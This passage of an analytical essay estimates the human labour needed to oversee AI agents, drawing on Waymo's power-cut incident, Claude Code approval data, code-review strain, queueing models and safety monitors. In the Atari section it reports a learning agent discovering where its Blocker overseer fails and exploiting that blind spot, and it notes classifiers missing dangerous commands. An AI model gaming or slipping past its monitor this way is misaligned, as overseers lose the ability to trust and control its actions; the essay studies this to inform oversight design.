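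The shortage also affected people outside Waymo. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in remote-assistance requests had delayed its answers on the hotline. The burden formula would not include the time that dispatchers and ambulance crews lost.

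Waymo and the city each had an interest in how they described the event. Waymo argued in its filing that it raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator needed to address. The city wants the regulator to require emergency plans and publish data on stopped cars. It counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also counted at least four cases in which emergency crews moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. The city's figure is probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records, but the city also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

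Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing partly supports him, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. But the firefighters had to move a car at the substation more than two hours before the surge, so a shortage of remote staff cannot explain every problem that day.

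### Fewer requests under a new rule

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said at the March hearing that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such an outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

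The cars should therefore make fewer requests in the next power cut, even if they drive no better than before. Part of the change is a higher threshold for asking, much like a larger alpha in a conservative imitator. The 7,000 crossings give Waymo some reason to think the checks were unnecessary. But Waymo has not published how often a person told a car to wait at a dark signal when it would otherwise have gone, the figure needed to judge how useful the checks were.

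The other part of the change adds real information. A car at a single dark signal cannot tell whether one light has failed or a whole district has lost power. Once staff mark the region, one human decision replaces a separate confirmation for every car at every intersection. Copies of a conservative imitator could also save queries by pooling their answers, because when an event makes all of them ask at once, one person's answer often applies to many of them. Pooling would help less if the models needed hundreds of answers before they agreed, as in the travel agency experiment, or if each intersection really was different.

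### How often coding agents ask, and how often users look

Coding agents raise the problem of thresholds more directly, because users can set the threshold themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. A user who finds this tedious can turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used these settings in late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit is the turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

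| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms of the first section, users move from robot-gated to human-gated control as they gain experience. Permission requests fall because the user has switched them off, so the drop isn't evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic notes that some people may just be changing a default that never suited them.

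The interruption rate leaves out the time users spend watching. A later analysis by Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, but it is unknown how much of that time they spend watching.

Counting interruptions also understates the number of handovers, because control returns to the user at the end of every turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If every turn were that long and started as soon as the last one ended, an hour would contain 80 handovers but only about seven interruptions. The longest turns return control to the user far less often. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

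The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A conservative imitator should also ask more often on hard tasks if they make its models disagree. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

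Many of these questions would remain even if the agent knew its user perfectly. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops offered a choice between approaches, 13% clarified a vague request and 11% sought approval. Another 21% gathered diagnostic information or test results, and 12% requested credentials or access. A model that predicts the user's decisions can help with choices and approvals, but it cannot produce a password or a test result that exists only on the user's machine. If people must supply these, about a third of the stops would remain however well the agent learned from its user.

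Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents built on Anthropic's models took on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agents may therefore get less supervision on the tasks where they are most uncertain.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save people's attention. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals. But a series of individually reversible actions can still do harm, and someone or something first has to recognise the irreversible ones. In this study, Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

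Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its agents can work alone, concluded that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of a set of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable to the length of a turn, because METR measures the human's working time, not the agent's. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to stop checking. Within the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of competence than the approval figures because results improved as interventions fell, though it comes from the developer's own staff.

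### Twice as much code to review

Some of the human work moves to the end of the task. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. A reviewer can check hundreds of an agent's decisions after a single handover, so they spend little time switching between tasks, but each intervention takes longer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave staff unlimited use of AI coding tools. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%, and output per developer was nearly double its former level in the tenth month.

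Review capacity did not grow to match. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger than earlier ones. A reviewer with five hours a week would have 15 minutes for each of twenty reviews, down from 30 minutes for each of ten. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

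He and colleagues found that demand for review exceeded capacity, but the company still reached its target because it let the amount of human scrutiny per change fall. Had every change required the old level of scrutiny, human attention would have limited the system, because the extra work would have had to wait for reviewers. A conservative imitator would lose its guarantee if its designer let scrutiny fall in the same way.

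This may have done the company little harm. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews were unnecessary, or the automated ones caught the same faults. But these measures cover only problems that somebody noticed and repaired during the study. Colleagues also learn how the code works from reviews, and a company could lose that knowledge long before its revert rate rises.

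This study has the least obvious commercial interest behind it of the studies of deployed systems here. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing, and none of its employees is an author. The setting was favourable, however, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the gains elsewhere. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

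Open-source projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI-related projects. The share reviewed by a person other than the author was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators, the share reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024, when the paper's methods detected no AI-written changes, to below 30%. Human comments per line also fell for every kind of change, including those without detectable AI use, so busy reviewers may be giving everyone's work less attention.

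Reviewers have begun to use AI to cope with their workload. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Between 13% and 23% let it generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that people adopted AI review because the volume of pull requests was growing, not that AI review caused the growth. An AI summary can help a reviewer answer faster, but the reviewer then depends on any problems with the change being included in the summary.

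### Half a million lines and one old program

People can also spend less time helping an agent if they settle most questions in advance. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for JavaScript programmers, to the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, did much of the work with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he and his employer both benefit from a success story.

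Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to rewrite it, according to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. He instead planned to spend a week testing whether the model could do it, and first discussed the project with Claude for about three hours before it wrote any code. If the model had asked him one question per thousand lines, and each had taken two minutes to answer, he would have spent about 18 hours answering.

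People who prepare in one block avoid most of the time lost to switching between tasks. Cohen and colleagues' proposal to begin with a run of human demonstrations would have the same benefit. But preparing this way works only for questions that people can foresee. Porting software is unusually well suited to it, because the old program already specifies how the new one should behave. When the model is unsure what a function should do, it can often consult the existing code, which records the original programmers' decisions, instead of asking a person.

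Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the new version since June 17, 2026, and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer, checked his own installation and found a Bun version number newer than the latest public release. His check supports the claim that the port is in use, but it cannot show how much supervision the work took or how many of the model's decisions a person examined.

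## How many people long tasks and parallel agents would need

Sumner's rewrite was a single project with one person in charge. A company that runs thousands of agents at once has to know how many people must be available to answer them. It can make a first estimate from four numbers:

- N, the number of agents running at once
- r, the number of decisions each agent makes per second
- q, the query rate
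- h, the seconds of human time each query takes, including the time to switch over and understand the situation

Together, the agents make N × r decisions per second, and a share q of these lead to queries. Each query occupies one person for h seconds, so the average number of people busy answering is

people on duty = N × r × q × h.

Dividing the number of agents by this figure gives

agents per supervisor = 1 / (r × q × h).

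Roboticists call this second quantity "fan-out", as Hoque and colleagues note.

### Thirty thousand agents

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Both Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* give this figure. These agents are not conservative imitators, so the figure is only an indication of how many agents one company already runs. In the table, each agent is assumed to make a decision every ten seconds, and each query is assumed to take 30 seconds of a person's time.

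| Query rate | Queries per second | People on duty | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 9,000 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 30 | 900 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 90 | 333 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 9 | 3,333 |

The formula overstates how many people are needed, because an agent makes no other decisions while it waits for an answer. At 1%, an agent works for 1,000 seconds and then stops for 30, which reduces the 900 people to 874. At 10%, the same correction reduces 9,000 to about 6,900.

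Even the 10% row is realistic for some current systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step is a decision and each intervention answers a query, those systems have a query rate of about 10% or higher.

The assumed pace is probably too fast for Anthropic's agents. According to Mint, an automatic monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. That is about one decision every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents. At this pace, a 1% query rate would need about 112 people on duty, and a 0.01% rate would need about one.

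The monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. If a person had spent 30 seconds answering each one, the work would have taken 177 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. People actually see only about 50 cases a week, which come from a second monitor that examines transcripts after the agents have acted. The workload is this small because the agents may act unless a program blocks them, whereas a conservative imitator may act only as far as its top models agree. The figures exclude the time employees spend assigning and supervising the agents' work.

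### Shifts, queues and tired reviewers

Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. Suppose an employee works 1,700 hours a year, in eight-hour shifts that include the 80 minutes of breaks May Mobility gives its agents. That leaves about 1,420 hours at the desk, so each post needs about six employees. The 900 posts in the 1% case would require about 5,600 employees, and the nine posts in the 0.01% case would require 56.

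These numbers are still too low, because they assume that everyone on duty is always busy. Requests arrive unevenly, and nobody can use a quiet minute to answer requests that have not come yet. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, models human answers with a standard formula from queueing theory. It assumes that requests arrive independently at random times and that answer times vary around an average. For one person whose answers take 30 seconds on average, the formula gives these waits:

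| Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before the person starts on a request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

At 100%, the expected wait grows without limit. Larger teams need less spare time per person. If the requests would keep nine people busy, the average wait is 20 seconds with a team of ten and under three seconds with a team of twelve. If the requests would keep 900 people busy, a team of 930 reduces the wait to about a fifth of a second. But larger teams have this advantage only if everyone can answer every agent. If the queries required 100 different kinds of expertise in equal amounts, the company would need 100 teams of 12, or 1,200 people, and the waits would still be longer than with the team of 930.

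SARC compares the expected wait for a person's answer with the time during which an action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, the designer must hire more people, let the agents ask less often, or forbid that kind of action. When nobody can answer in time, the system treats the action as denied. A conservative imitator's guarantee would not cover this default, just as it would not cover a car braking while it waits for an answer.

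Busy reviewers also give worse answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a program that refers five hundred actions a day to its human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because a tired reviewer starts to approve everything. In its model, safety peaks when the program refers only some of the actions. Test results from Anthropic fit this pattern. According to the website Hyrax, testers who reviewed an agent's commands blocked about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who answers a query every 30 seconds reaches 50 in 25 minutes.

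Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees only 40 of the commands, including eight dangerous ones, blocks 1.4 dangerous commands on average at the rate for the first 50 prompts. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 blocks about 0.6, because almost all of the dangerous commands come after the first 50 prompts, when reviewers block a smaller share of them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also suggests slipping known errors into the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. If these tests raised the number of queries by 2%, the 900 posts would become 918.

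### When requests come together

The queueing formula does not apply when one event triggers many requests, as in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose 12 people serve the 30,000 agents at a query rate of 0.01%, and a software update makes a tenth of the agents query at once. The team can answer 0.4 queries a second, but the other agents keep sending almost 0.3 a second, so the team needs more than seven hours to clear the 3,000 extra queries. A team of 930, large enough for a 1% query rate, would clear them in about 23 minutes. A lower query rate therefore requires fewer staff, but the smaller team takes much longer to clear a sudden burst.

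A backlog can also build up gradually. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and agents in which unresolved requests carry over from one work period to the next. In the simulation, agents ask for help more often as technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) accumulates. If the agents send 50 requests per period and people resolve 40, the backlog reaches 100 after ten periods, not counting the extra requests caused by technical debt.

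### A sixteen-hour task

Long tasks cause difficulties even with a single agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. The agent may finish sooner, but if it takes 16 hours and makes a decision every ten seconds, it makes 5,760 decisions.

The chance of finishing without a query is (1 − q)^5,760, assuming each decision has the same independent chance, q, of causing one. For half of runs to finish without a query, the query rate can be at most about 0.012%. At 1%, the agent would make about 58 queries per task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that tasks lasting weeks could follow in 2027 if the trend holds. For a task of 160 working hours to have the same 50% chance of finishing without a query, the query rate would have to fall to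 about 0.0012%.

Claude Code's permission requests cause the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, they prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away.

An agent can spend much of a run waiting for answers. At a 1% query rate, it works for 1,000 seconds between queries. If each answer takes ten minutes to arrive, the agent is idle 37.5% of the time, and the 16-hour task takes 25.6 hours. An agent that worked ten times as fast would make the same 58 queries in 1.6 hours of work, so with the same ten-minute waits it would be idle 86% of the time.

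Each query may also take more human time as a task goes on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a supervisor has to keep a mental model of a large and varied stream of information. Someone who answers a query in the fifteenth hour may first have to read what the agent did in the previous fourteen. If this raised the average time per query from 30 seconds to ten minutes, the 0.01% row would require 180 people instead of nine.

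### An estimate from Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early estimate of this kind. They wanted a program to learn Atari games by trial and error without ever causing an outcome they had declared catastrophic. In Pong, for example, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person.

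They calculate the human time as

C = t × ρ × K.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, K is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker must see in training, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and K was 120, which gives 4.4 hours.

Once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the program had avoided it that reliably from the start, the person would have had to watch for 110 days to see 120 attempts. A safer learner can therefore require more supervision, because the Blocker learns from the learner's mistakes.

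For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues considered a Blocker that would keep the player from ever walking off a ledge. A learning program might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated that watching it would take a person at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching 100 million frames would take about 22,000 hours, or 13 working years of 1,700 hours each.

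The person spends nearly all of this time watching safe behaviour. Judging only the 120 attempted catastrophes in Pong would take 96 seconds. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the program nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. They add that the algorithm deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. A conservative imitator meets that condition for actions the demonstrator would never take, but only while the correct model is among its top models.

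The Pong program also kept attempting catastrophic actions about once in 100 games after it had mastered the game. When the researchers turned off its learning and removed the randomness from its choices, the attempts stopped. They concluded that continued training made the program forget what it had learned about catastrophes. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently, and without it a person would have had to keep blocking these actions.

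### What each saving gives up

Grouping queries reduces switching time. Suppose 25 of the 30 seconds are spent understanding the situation and five answering. Ten queries about the same situation would then take 75 seconds instead of 300, and the 900 posts in the 1% case would fall to 225. But at that rate, a single agent takes almost three hours of work to produce ten queries, and it has to stop at the first one unless it has unrelated work to do. Thirty thousand agents together produce ten queries in a third of a second, but grouping those saves little if each agent's situation is different.

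If agents can stop safely until morning, the company needs no night shift. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how a system can pause the action, show the reviewer the context, record the decision and continue accordingly. At a query rate of 0.01%, about 56% of agents would still be working after a 16-hour night without staff. At 1%, almost none would be, because an agent makes its first query after 17 minutes on average.

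Agents waiting for answers would sit idle overnight, and their queries would pile up. Even at 0.01%, about 13,000 queries would be waiting when the staff arrived, and answering them within an hour would take about 110 people instead of nine. The situation may also have changed by then, for example because a colleague edited the same file.

People can also approve a plan instead of each action. If someone spends five minutes reviewing one plan for each 16-hour task, 30,000 agents need about 156 people on duty. That is far fewer than at a 1% query rate with 30-second answers, but far more than at 0.01%. People may also pay more attention to plans. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. This could be partly because plans contain more to disagree with.

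A person who approves a plan gives up control over its steps. Someone who approves an update to a customer database, for example, has not chosen the command that deletes old records. If a conservative imitator treated a whole plan as one action, its guarantee would cover which plans it adopts but not how it carries them out. Its models would also have to agree on entire plans, so it would probably query the person about nearly every plan.

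Sharing answers helps most when many copies face the same questions. In the travel agency experiment, the imitator needed about 490 answers. If 30,000 copies each learned the same preferences separately, people would spend about 122,000 hours answering, at 30 seconds per answer. If the copies shared every answer, this would fall to about four hours. But the copies would have to hold back their own queries while waiting for a shared answer, because together they make 90,000 decisions in the 30 seconds it takes a person to respond. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the sales representative approved an excessive discount by accident, every copy could start offering it.

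Heavy pre-training replaces live answers with recorded ones. Lowering the query rate from 1% to 0.01% would free 891 posts, or 7.8 million hours of work a year. If a million hours of demonstrations achieved this, the work saved would make up for the time spent recording them in about seven weeks. But like the sales representative's month of routine emails, those demonstrations may contain little information about the rare situations that matter most.

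Better accuracy after pre-training does not guarantee a much lower workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation using a method called READY, in which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. Perhaps the second was better at recognising which of its answers might be wrong.

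### Letting a model answer for the human

The company can save the most by having a trained model answer in the person's place. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check each action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. Users at business customers that adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests, although those customers may have differed from the others to begin with.

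In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic had already given approval fatigue as a reason for the change. In the test Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 143. On this evidence, people who click through permission requests are a weak safeguard, and replacing them with the classifier may improve safety, although it still missed 116 of the commands.

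Those figures come from a fixed set of commands, but an agent that learns by trial and error can also discover what its overseer misses, as Saunders and colleagues found in the game Road Runner. Their program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and the Blocker was supposed to prevent this. After 16 million frames, the program learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate them.

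If a substitute answered a conservative imitator's queries in place of a human, the safety guarantee would depend on how trustworthy that substitute is. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to interrupt a robot, how to correct it and when to return control. It keeps human takeover as a fallback, so someone must still be on call.

A less drastic option is to have a model help the supervisor. Hoque and colleagues describe work by Swamy and colleagues, whose system learned one person's preferences as they supervised four robots, then helped them supervise twelve. The person still made the decisions, but could overlook a robot if the system misjudged which ones needed attention.

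### Computing costs, skill and human attention

An agent that makes one decision every ten seconds makes 360 an hour. The table shows what human answers would cost for each hour of an agent's work, also assuming that the people who answer cost $50 an hour.

| Query rate | 30-second answers | Ten-minute answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.015 | $0.30 |
| 1% | $1.50 | $30 |
| 10% | $15 | $300 |

gentic.news reports that Claude agents worked for 800 hours on an AI safety project for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. This is a second-hand figure for a single project. If it is typical, computing costs 15 times as much as the human answers when the query rate is 1% and each answer takes 30 seconds. The two costs would be equal at a query rate of 15% with 30-second answers, or 0.75% with ten-minute answers.

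Computing power is therefore likely to be the first limit on routine work with few queries and short answers. A conservative imitator would reach this limit sooner than an ordinary agent, because it has to run all its top models. If each of ten models cost as much as the agents in the safety project, computing would cost $225 an hour.

Human attention can be the limit even when it is a small part of the budget, because a company cannot quickly hire people who understand specialised work. According to The Next Web, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The Decoder relates this to Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. At a 1% query rate with 30-second answers, a 16-hour task needs 29 minutes of human time, so even infinitely fast computers could complete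 it at most about 34 times as fast. With ten-minute answers, they could complete it less than three times as fast.

Human attention is also the likely limit when many agents ask at once, or when an answer must come within seconds. More staff could clear a backlog sooner, but they could not shorten each person's reaction time. Saunders and colleagues note that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation, which rules out human intervention in some fast tasks.

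A query doesn't help if the demonstrator isn't skilled enough to give a better answer than what the agent would have done alone. In a comparison reported by gentic.news, Anthropic's best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If those results held generally, answers from such researchers would make the agent's next step worse more often than they improved it. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

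People can still teach AI models to do other work better. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. An imitator could still improve by learning from those employees if they had time to answer its queries.
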